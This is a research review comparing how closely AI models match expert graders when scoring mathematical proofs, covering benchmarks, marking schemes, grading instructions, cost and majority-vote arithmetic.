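The most informative experiment is on ProofBench, where Ma and colleagues (2025) had six models score the same proofs with no extra material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, and with both. The table gives each model's mean absolute error in points out of 7, so lower is better.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
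|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose error barely changed with a reference solution but fell by more than half with a marking scheme.

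Only o3 did better with both the reference solution and the marking scheme than with the scheme alone, and even that gain may not come from the reference solution. Ma and colleagues told judges with only a scheme to follow it exactly, but told judges with both documents to treat the scheme as advice. When they ran three of the models with both documents and strict instructions, the errors were 1.10 for o3, 1.27 for o4-mini and 1.23 for Gemini, all slightly higher than with the scheme alone. With similar instructions, the reference solution seems to add nothing to a good scheme.

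The two documents helped most with weak proofs. Without them, o3 scored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, o3 gave scores 0.8 points higher with both documents than with neither. This suggests the documents helped o3 tell how much of the problem a proof had solved, rather than simply making it stricter. That help matters most when the judge cannot solve the problem itself. On problems where o3's own proofs had scored 2 or less, its grades without the documents were an average of 1.4 points too high.

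The choice between flexible and strict instructions also made a difference:

| Judge, with both documents | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |

Strict instructions lowered all three models' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This helped o4-mini and Gemini, which had been too generous, and hurt o3, whose average was already right. This difference in bias may be a simpler explanation than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the strongest model can apply a scheme flexibly while weaker ones need firmer guidance. Strict instructions also made all three models slightly worse at ranking the proofs of a problem, so they did not improve the models' judgement of individual proofs. Anyone deciding whether to use strict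 instructions should first measure the judge's bias on some expert-graded proofs, since a newer model may be too generous or too harsh.

In the last experiment, Ma and colleagues gave o3 marking schemes other than the one the human experts had used. With only a reference solution, o3's error was 1.33. Adding the experts' scheme cut this by 0.37 points. A new scheme from the same model and prompt as the experts' scheme cut it by only 0.17, and one that o3 wrote cut it by 0.13, so changing the scheme removed more than half of the benefit.

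The experts had checked the original schemes, so some of this loss may be because those schemes were better. But two equally good schemes can divide the points differently. If the experts' scheme gives 2 points for a lemma and the judge's gives 3, the judge will be wrong by a point whenever a proof contains little else. Some of the apparent improvement in mathematical judgement in these experiments is therefore knowledge of the experts' conventions. That knowledge is still useful when the judge is meant to apply those conventions, but the results are weaker evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

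### Why other experiments found little effect

Dekoninck and colleagues ran a similar test on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus and found almost no benefit from giving AI judges a reference solution. Eight judges marked each proof correct or incorrect, with and without the solution. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 82.7%, and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%. The largest gain was 4.7 percentage points and the average was about 1. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points, so the researchers considered none of the gains significant.

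This conflicts with the ProofBench results less than it seems to. The judges received a reference solution but no marking scheme, and on ProofBench, too, a reference solution alone helped Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 only a little. A reference solution shows one way to complete the proof, but it doesn't specify how much credit a partial proof earns or which omissions are acceptable.

The grading scale probably matters as well. A judge only has to find one fatal error to reject a proof, but to give it 2 points instead of 4, the judge has to know how close the argument came to a solution. Mahdavi and colleagues saw this difference in a single judge, their baseline, which was poor at partial credit but separated proofs worth at least 5 points from the rest fairly well. Problem-specific help is more useful when the judge has to award partial credit.

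QEDBench appears to present a harder challenge, because its rubrics are specific to each problem and do give partial credit. Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro score proofs from 0 to 1 under the benchmark's expert rubric and under its course rubric, which is stricter about advanced theorems. The model's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, with mean absolute errors of 0.13 and 0.14. They conclude that the model grades largely by its own standard of correctness rather than by the rubric, and that more detailed instructions will bring diminishing returns.

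That may be true, but the experiment compares two detailed rubrics and doesn't test grading without one. The two rubrics can also be very similar. For a problem about paths in a graph, the 0.75 level of both rubrics covers applying the main assumption to a set of the wrong size and getting a bound slightly wrong. A judge that followed each rubric perfectly would give many proofs the same score under both.

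The human scores complicate the comparison further. The experts were supposed to use only the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric should agree with them less. But Gonzalez and colleagues also report that the experts routinely took off 0.5 or more when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip the central derivation, which is closer to the course standard. If the experts were grading to a standard somewhere between the two rubrics, we would expect similar correlations even from a judge that followed whichever rubric it was given.

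A third result concerns whose standard a rubric reflects. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a way to repair rubrics without human scores. Five AI judges from three companies applied each line of a rubric to sample texts. An editing model then rewrote the lines the judges disagreed on most. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other lines. The texts were news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues, not proofs.

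For the news summaries, repairing the disputed lines raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two graders. Rewriting the other lines barely changed alpha. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change after the repair, and neither kind of agreement clearly improved on the other two sets of texts. In all three sets, agreement with people was slightly lower after repairing the disputed lines than after rewriting the others, though the differences could be due to chance.

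The editing model could not know which reading of an ambiguous line the human graders had in mind. If it chose one and made it clear, the judges would then agree on that reading, whether or not it was right. The same would happen if a model clarified the divisibility scheme by settling on "finds an even factor". Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear lines, then human scores or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

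They also found that an AI judge can misapply a negatively worded criterion. One criterion in the medical rubric counts as met only if the response does *not* ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a response that consisted entirely of such questions, correctly explained that it failed the criterion, and then recorded the criterion as met. Marking schemes for proofs should therefore state what a solution must do to earn each point, and avoid criteria that a solution meets by not doing something.

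Together, the experiments suggest that a marking scheme helps an AI judge when the judge has to give partial credit, the scheme contains facts about the problem that the judge would struggle to work out, and the scheme expresses the standard the human graders actually used. The ProofBench experiment met all three conditions, while each of the others lacked at least one.

### The evidence on human graders

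All the controlled comparisons above tested AI judges. People wrote the schemes and supplied the scores for comparison, but none of these studies had people grade the same proofs with and without a scheme. The case for using schemes with human graders rests on long practice at olympiads and on the agreement reported by panels that used them.

In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt*, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants used the same rubric and gave the same grade for solution quality 86.67% of the time. An AI judge using that rubric agreed with the graduate assistants 67.33% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.67%. The judge often found a real mistake but classed it as more serious than the assistants did, and it penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. The assistants knew the course's conventions, so much of their agreement may have come from this shared knowledge rather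 than the rubric. A grader from another university might disagree with them about which mistakes are "major" or "minor" as much as the AI judge did.

In an audit by Ospanov and colleagues, two experts scored 50 proofs into which a model had planted errors matching particular lines of a marking scheme. Their scores never differed by more than one point, but were identical for only 51% of the proofs. A good scheme could plausibly produce this pattern, because it can prevent one grader from giving a 2 and the other a 5 while still leaving room for a one-point difference. Unlike the planted errors, though, students' mistakes often don't match any line of the scheme exactly.

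A direct test of whether a marking scheme reduces disagreement would not be difficult. Researchers could give half the graders a scheme and the other half only the 0–7 scale, have everyone score the same proofs, and compare the spread of scores in each half. They would also need an independent panel to decide what score each proof deserved, because a badly worded scheme could make graders agree more closely on the wrong score.

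## How closely AI judges match expert graders

In 2025, the best AI judge of olympiad proofs agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. In 2026, a newer model from the same company passed more than a third of the university-level proofs that experts had failed. Both results can be right because the two tests used different mathematics, pass marks, instructions and statistics.

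### Pass or fail on olympiad proofs

The 2025 result comes from the 292 test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, 36% of which are correct. Dekoninck and colleagues tested AI judges on these proofs. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict with a single reading and with a majority vote over five readings.

| Judge | One reading | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
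| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Two human graders agreed 90.4% of the time, so Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs at a human level. But the human figure comes from the double-graded proofs in the whole corpus, not from the test proofs. The researchers say this makes little difference because the test proofs are a uniform sample of the corpus. However, the share of correct proofs, which is 43% in the whole corpus, differs slightly between the two samples. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the test shows that GPT-5 and the graders were close but not which was better.

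An estimated 5% of the human verdicts are wrong. If those wrong verdicts are random, a judge that matches 90.8% of the human verdicts is right about 95% of the time, as often as a human grader. But if GPT-5 missed the same errors in the proofs as the graders did, the test counted its mistakes as correct verdicts.

GPT-5's false pass rate was also at most about 14%. This limit assumes that all of the roughly 27 proofs on which its majority verdict differed from the human one were false passes, out of about 187 that the humans failed.

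Models were often worse at judging their own proofs. o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of the proofs it wrote, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini showed the same pattern, but Qwen3-235B did not. A model that uses a false lemma when writing a proof may well accept the same lemma when grading it.

### University-level proofs

QEDBench is a harder test for judges. Gonzalez and colleagues had five models write proofs for its 272 problems, which come from ten fields. Experts and seven AI judges scored the proofs. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counts as a pass.

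| Judge | Proofs passed | False pass rate | False fail rate | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |
| A rule that passes everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 68% |

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The whole-number percentages follow from that figure and the published rates. The version of QEDBench that Gonzalez and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 gives the same 74.8% and 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick.

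DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', and Gonzalez and colleagues describe this as the best alignment. But DeepSeek-V3 wrongly passed more proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro did and also wrongly failed more, and these errors partly cancelled out in its pass rate.

One of the missed flaws was in a proof about the numbers a + b√5, where a and b are rational. The proof needed to show that a map φ that preserves addition and multiplication leaves every rational number q unchanged, but it assumed that φ(q) = q. An expert gave the proof 0.5 because of this circular argument. All seven judges missed the flaw, and several, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, gave full marks. As in argument (b), the claim is true but the reason given for it is bad. A correct proof is short. Since φ(1) = 1, adding 1s gives φ(n) = n for whole numbers, and dividing extends this to fractions.

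### What counts as a false pass

QEDBench's pass mark of 0.9 makes some small disagreements look serious. A proof with one small mistake that doesn't affect the rest of the proof gets 0.75 and fails. If an expert gives 0.75 and a judge gives 0.9, the result is a false pass, just as if the expert had given 0. Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs at 0.75, especially in analysis, so near misses may account for many of the false passes. In the ICML version, they report further analyses, including one of binary decisions, that rule out the coarse scale as a simple explanation for the judges' leniency, but the pass mark still determines which proofs count as bad.

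The instructions may have hurt some judges more than others. Each judge had to return only a score, then justify it in response to a second prompt. GPT-5.2 Pro reasons internally before it answers, but Llama 4 Maverick does not, so it had to choose a score without first working through the proof. Its 74.8% may therefore not show how well it would do if it could write out its checks before scoring.

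The printed prompt also has slots for the rubric and the solution but not for the problem, so a judge could miss it when a solution changes the problem. One task was to prove that any cut in a graph, meaning the set of edges between two groups of its points, splits into minimal cuts. GPT-5 Pro assumed that the graph was finite. The expert took off points because the theorem also covers infinite graphs, but GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all gave full marks. Unless the rubric mentioned infinite graphs, these judges may have had no indication that the theorem covered them.

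Errors by the experts would also raise the measured false pass rates. The 48 experts spent just over 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. That is enough time for one careful reading, but if two experts graded each proof, each would have had little more than 20 minutes. If the experts gave the wrong verdict on 5% of proofs at random, about 11% of the proofs they failed would actually be good, and a perfect judge would appear to have a false pass rate of 11%. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate was 38%, so occasional expert mistakes cannot explain most of its false passes.

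### Differences between fields

Averages over all ten fields hide large differences between fields. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 points higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs an average of 0.15 points lower than the experts did, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think that AI judges in combinatorics give credit for arguments that only look rigorous. They suggest that experts in complex analysis accept implicit steps in standard integrals, while the AI judges deduct points unless the derivation is written out in full.

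Part of this pattern could arise even if a judge treated every field alike. Suppose a judge passes 38% of bad proofs and fails 9% of good ones in every field. It would pass about 59% of proofs in a field where 40% are good, which looks generous, and about 86% in a field where 90% are good, which looks harsh. The share of good proofs does vary by field in QEDBench. Models wrote nearly flawless proofs in complex analysis, but in combinatorics the experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's.

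The mix of proofs probably does not fully explain why DeepSeek-V3's average score was 0.14 too low in complex analysis. The model failed 12.3% of good proofs overall. Even if all the proofs had been perfect and it had given 0 to 12.3% of them, its average would have been only 0.12 too low. It was therefore probably harsher in complex analysis than in other fields. Anyone using a judge in one field should measure both error rates in that field before adjusting its scores.

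### Requiring the right reason

Kong and colleagues tested 11 models as judges on AdvancedMathBench in July 2026, using 888 machine-written proofs from undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam mathematics. Each model had to give a verdict on a proof and explain it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared the explanation with an expert's annotations, and people agreed with 96.7% of its assessments.

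The main score is *balanced F1*, which combines the share of good proofs accepted, a, with the share of bad proofs rejected, r:

balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r)

This average is closer to the lower of the two shares, so a judge can't get a high score by accepting everything. The table's last column uses only rejections made for the right reason.

| Judge | Good proofs accepted | Bad proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1 with reasons |
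|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

Across all 11 models, the average true negative rate (the share of bad proofs rejected) fell by 12.3 percentage points, from about 57% to 45%, when a rejection counted only if the model's reason was correct. A wrong reason would matter to a teacher who passes the explanation on to a student, or to a developer who uses it to tell a model what to repair, but it might not matter to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs.

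These rates are for proofs that are hard to judge. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. Most judges would probably do better on an unselected set, so the comparison between judges is more useful than the rates themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected hardly any good proofs but accepted 62% of the bad ones, while GPT-5.5 made both kinds of mistake at similar rates.

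GPT-5.5's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances also had different causes. Kong and colleagues analyzed 95 good proofs that it rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Clearer instructions about the audience might prevent some of these. Of 112 bad proofs that it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and false claims, and 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. Rules about how serious such errors are can help only if the judge notices the errors first.

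Models that wrote good proofs were not reliably good at judging them. Kong and colleagues compared the two skills on 31 qualifying-exam problems and found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between a model's proof-writing score and its balanced F1 for judging. Better writers tended to reject more bad proofs (correlation 0.78) but also to accept fewer good ones (−0.49). These correlations are rough because they come from only 11 models, but they are a reason not to choose a judge by its olympiad score.

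Training on expert annotations helped more. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter judge this way. On 94 held-out proofs, it achieved a balanced F1 of 79.1 for verdicts alone, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The score rose to 82.1 when the judge read each proof eight separate times and accepted it only if every reading passed it. The training and test annotations followed the same protocol, so some of this gain may come from learning these experts' conventions.

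### Awarding partial credit

Rating how good a flawed proof is is harder for AI judges. IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues introduced in November 2025, tests this by having a judge sort olympiad solutions into four categories, from correct to incorrect. The judge sees only the problem and the solution. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

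| Judge, 2025 | Right category | Mean absolute error, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 50.2% | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 |

The IMO gold version of Gemini Deep Think wrote by far the best proofs in the study, earning 65.7% of the points on the advanced problems, compared with 20.5% for o3. The two models were almost equally good at judging solutions to those same problems.

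A judge's average scores over many problems match human averages much more closely, but how closely depends on the models being graded. On the advanced problems, Luong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.93 for 14 public models and 0.87 for 170 internal systems. The internal systems were all versions of a single model in development, so they may have been closer in quality and therefore harder to rank. A developer choosing between two similar versions has less reason to trust the judge's averages than someone comparing models from different companies.

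In 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested models as graders on solutions with planted errors. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, no model reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, while the study's two experts reached 0.76.

All of these proofs came from models or from researchers who planted errors. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied real coursework, using 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI system graded each answer with the same rubric. The AI system used two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini to grade and a third to choose between their grades. The table shows how often each pair of graders agreed on a solution's quality.

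| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistants and o3-mini | Undergraduate assistants and o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |

Over all five parts, the graduate assistants agreed with the undergraduates 19 percentage points more often than with o3-mini. Part E accounts for about three-fifths of that difference. On part D, o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistants almost as often as the undergraduates did. Each part had 30 answers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap on part E is too large to be due to sampling chance.

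Mahinpei and colleagues point out that later parts depended on earlier ones, so a grader has to decide whether to deduct points again in part E for a mistake in part B. The assistants made allowances for such mistakes that o3-mini did not. o3-mini was usually too harsh, whereas Llama 4 Maverick was far too lenient on QEDBench. o3-mini was also old and fairly small by the time the study appeared in February 2026, so the study provides little evidence of how current models would grade the same answers.

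### Why "human level" and "38% of bad proofs" can both be true

Some of the contrast between the Open Proof Corpus and QEDBench comes from the choice of statistic. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the bad proofs in QEDBench but agreed with the experts on about 82% of all proofs, because only a third of the proofs were bad. Reporting only the 82% would make the judge seem much safer to rely on.

The base rate cannot explain the rest of the gap. The corpus test set contains a larger share of bad proofs than QEDBench, so a lenient judge should do worse there. A judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates from QEDBench would have matched the human verdicts on only about 73% of the corpus proofs. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes on those proofs, matching 90.8% of the verdicts with a false pass rate of at most 14%.

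The pass marks are one likely reason. Many proofs that get 0.75 in QEDBench would pass under the corpus rules, which require only 5 points out of 7. As an invented example, suppose half of the proofs that QEDBench's experts failed were near misses, and a judge passed 60% of those and 16% of the others. Its false pass rate would be 38%. Changing only the pass mark, so that the near misses counted as good proofs, would lower the rate to 16%, close to the limit for GPT-5.

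The proofs also differed. About 84% of the corpus problems are at high school level, where the acceptable methods are fairly standard. University problems require a judge to know more theorems and to decide which ones a proof may cite. Stronger models, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, wrote some of the QEDBench proofs, and their flaws are probably harder to find than those in a weak model's proof. Neither study varied the level of the mathematics separately from the models that wrote the proofs, so the results don't show which mattered more.

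The judges also received different instructions. Dekoninck and colleagues put considerable effort into writing clear prompts for a yes-or-no verdict, while QEDBench required a score on a six-level scale. Dekoninck and colleagues give similar reasons why *Proof or Bluff?* found AI judges unreliable a few months earlier: it used few problems, older models and a points scale.

The choice of model matters within each test too. Agreement in the corpus ranged from 61% to 91%, and QEDBench's false pass rates ranged from 38.0% to 74.8%. In 2025, GPT-5 could reasonably be described as judging high school competition proofs as well as people, but GPT-4.1 could not be described that way on the same proofs.

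### The newest judges

The most recent results on proofs come from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026), which mainly describes how to train small judges with labels from Lean but also tests four commercial models. It reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good proofs accepted and the share of bad proofs rejected, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

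| Judge | IMO-GradingBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7% | 83.1% |

For IMO-GradingBench, only fully correct solutions counted as good, so near misses were again failures. The judges had no reference solution. Claude Fable 5.1's false pass and false fail rates average 14.6%, so its false pass rate could be as high as 29% if it never failed a good proof. Its balanced accuracy of 85.4% can't be compared directly with o3's 54.0% from 2025, because o3 had to choose among four categories.

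Two human graders who each made random errors on 5% of proofs would score about 90% against each other on this measure. Claude Fable 5.1 scores a few points lower, but the 5% error rate comes from the Open Proof Corpus, which has a more lenient pass mark. The original Hard2Verify labels count five invalid solutions as valid, so a perfect judge would score 94% against them if all the other labels are right.

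Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had the four models label every step in 200 proofs whose original labels came from Lean. The models got all the steps right in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs, and in one set of runs all four mislabelled at least one step in the same 26 proofs. Some of the Lean labels are doubtful, because a sound step can fail in Lean for purely formal reasons. When Claude Opus 5 checked 60 steps labelled as one of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, it rated 26 of them as sound. The shared failures could therefore reflect a weakness common to all four models or mistakes in the labels.

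A cheaper model can do about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 with more help, so the set-up can matter as much as the model. The error rates Grayzel measured for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on IMO-GradingBench imply a balanced accuracy of about 86%, slightly above Claude Fable 5.1's. This does not make DeepSeek-V4-Flash the better judge, because it had a reference solution and 6 points was enough for a pass.

Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), updated on November 19, tests newer models on a related task: grading handwritten undergraduate answers in differential equations, linear algebra and computer science, many of which are calculations rather than proofs. Each rubric lists possible deductions, and the judge decides which apply. The score averages the share of real errors caught and the share of correct work not penalized. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 91.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 90.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon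 scored 89.5%. All of the top ten models missed real errors more often than they deducted points for correct work.

Vals AI then reran five models with one extra sentence in the instructions, telling them to deduct points whenever a rubric item applied and not to give students the benefit of the doubt. Scores moved by up to 4.5 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The share of errors that Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught rose by 11 percentage points, and it overtook GPT-6.1 Sol. In linear algebra, it had identified most of the errors it didn't deduct for, but had treated them as typos or minor ambiguities. Kimi K3's score barely changed, which suggests that it had not found the errors in the first place.

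## Setting up an AI judge: models, repeated runs and voting

A judge's price is a poor guide to its accuracy. In May 2026, Grayzel paid $32.45 to grade 200 olympiad proofs with Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.32 to grade them with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The cheaper model agreed with the human verdicts slightly more often. Extra readings, votes and stages also cost money, and some make the grades worse.

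### Does the judge have to be a frontier model?

Each of Grayzel's judges had a reference solution and decided whether a proof deserved at least 6 points out of 7.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Cohen's kappa | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5% | 0.673 | $1.73 |
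| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.655 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | $0.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. On the averages, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the majority vote were each still no more than 5 points worse than either frontier model, while Gemma-4-31B was clearly worse. When Grayzel ran the cheap models on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B by 87.3% to 84.2%, so 200 proofs are too few to choose between models this close.

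More reasoning didn't always help either. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost four times as much at its high reasoning setting and agreed with the humans exactly as often, while GPT-OSS-120B improved a lot with more reasoning. The frontier models' one remaining advantage was in ranking proofs by quality, where their scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models.

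Smaller models were less accurate than frontier models at judging proofs without a reference solution. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models only the problem and the proof. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When each model judged the same proof three times, the smaller models were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to return the same verdict every time.

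The gap came mainly from false passes. On average, the smaller models accepted bad proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting good proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues found two errors behind the false passes. Sometimes a judge repeated the flawed step in its own analysis and endorsed it. At other times it supplied the missing argument itself and credited the proof with it. In grading argument (b), for example, a judge making the second error might work out that two of four consecutive numbers are even and pass the proof, even though that fact is missing from it.

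The two studies are consistent if a reference solution makes judging easier. Grayzel suggests that a judge given a correct argument can compare the proof with it instead of constructing one. The choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference. The results on Grayzel's 200 proofs, converted to balanced accuracy, are about 89% for GPT-OSS-120B in its best run and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting, and the other study also tested both models.

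But the explanation is still untested. Naik and colleagues passed only proofs that had earned all 7 points and used different instructions. Neither study ran the same judges on the same proofs with and without a reference. Dekoninck and colleagues made that comparison on the Open Proof Corpus, where the reference raised accuracy by only about 1 point on average. Someone with reference solutions should therefore try a cheap model first, but measure its false pass rate before relying on it.

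### Asking the same question in different ways

A judge's instructions can matter more than its size. One strict prompt that told the judge to check a proof step by step cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model began to reject good proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a judge working line by line can miss how a later part of a proof resolves an apparent gap.

They then had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find errors. The search used 140 flawed proofs whose errors GPT-5 Mini had described with the help of reference solutions. It produced 12 prompts, and for almost every flawed proof, at least one led the model to the right error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found 108 of the 140. Another prompt used the judge's tendency to fix proofs by telling it to repair the proof and then fail the proof if the repair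 was not trivial.

The final version of the judge grades each proof 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. The proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 runs accept it. Failing a proof whenever any prompt led to a rejection would have discarded too many good proofs, since individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of them.

With this ensemble, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models'. It gave the same verdict three times in a row on 92.0% of the proofs, up from 76.8%. The gains on IMO-GradingBench are less convincing, because the search had used proofs from that benchmark. At the prices Grayzel paid, twelve readings by GPT-OSS-120B would cost about 2 cents, compared with 3.5 cents for one reading by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

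### Match the judge to the proofs

An AI judge that grades one kind of mathematics well may grade another less well. On the mostly high school proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders 85.4% of the time and o4-mini 83.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested both models on 560 proofs from the Putnam competition, where o4-mini again scored 83.8% but Gemini scored 70.9%.

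It is also safer to use a judge that did not write the proofs. In the ProofBench experiments, Ma and colleagues had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 grade proofs by all three models. Each made its largest errors on its own proofs. Gemini scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, but o3's proofs 0.09 points too low. DeepSeek-R1 also scored its own proofs too high, but o3 scored its own 0.37 points too low, so subtracting a fixed amount from the scores models give their own proofs would not work for every model.

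### The arithmetic of voting

Take three copies of the lenient judge from the invented example, which passes 20% of bad proofs and fails 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, a majority passes a bad proof when exactly two of them miss the flaw or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If all three have to pass the proof, only the last term counts, so the false pass rate falls to 0.8%. But the false fail rate rises, because a good proof then has to pass all three readings. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 72.9%, so the panel fails 27.1% of good proofs, compared with 2.8% under majority voting.

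Real judges share mistakes. Suppose that 10% of bad proofs contain a flaw that all three judges always miss. To keep each judge's overall false pass rate at 20%, each must miss one in nine of the other flaws. If those misses are independent, the rates become:

| False pass rate | One judge | Majority of three | All three must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| One bad proof in ten fools every judge | 20% | 13.1% | 10.1% |

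Requiring a unanimous vote is now only twice as safe as using a single judge, down from the 25 times it first appeared to be. Adding a hundred more judges that miss the same flaws could not bring the error rate below 10%.

### What voting did on 1,000 proofs

Grayzel combined the three cheap models in both ways on all of IMO-GradingBench. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted proofs that are good, and *recall* is the share of good proofs that the judge accepts. The false pass rates are calculated from precision, recall and the 34.1% of proofs that humans passed.

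| Rule | Precision | Recall | False pass rate | False pass rate if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 0.815 | 0.812 | 9.6% | |
| Majority of three | 0.744 | 0.912 | 16.2% | 8.5% |
| All three must pass | 0.855 | 0.777 | 6.8% | 0.5% |

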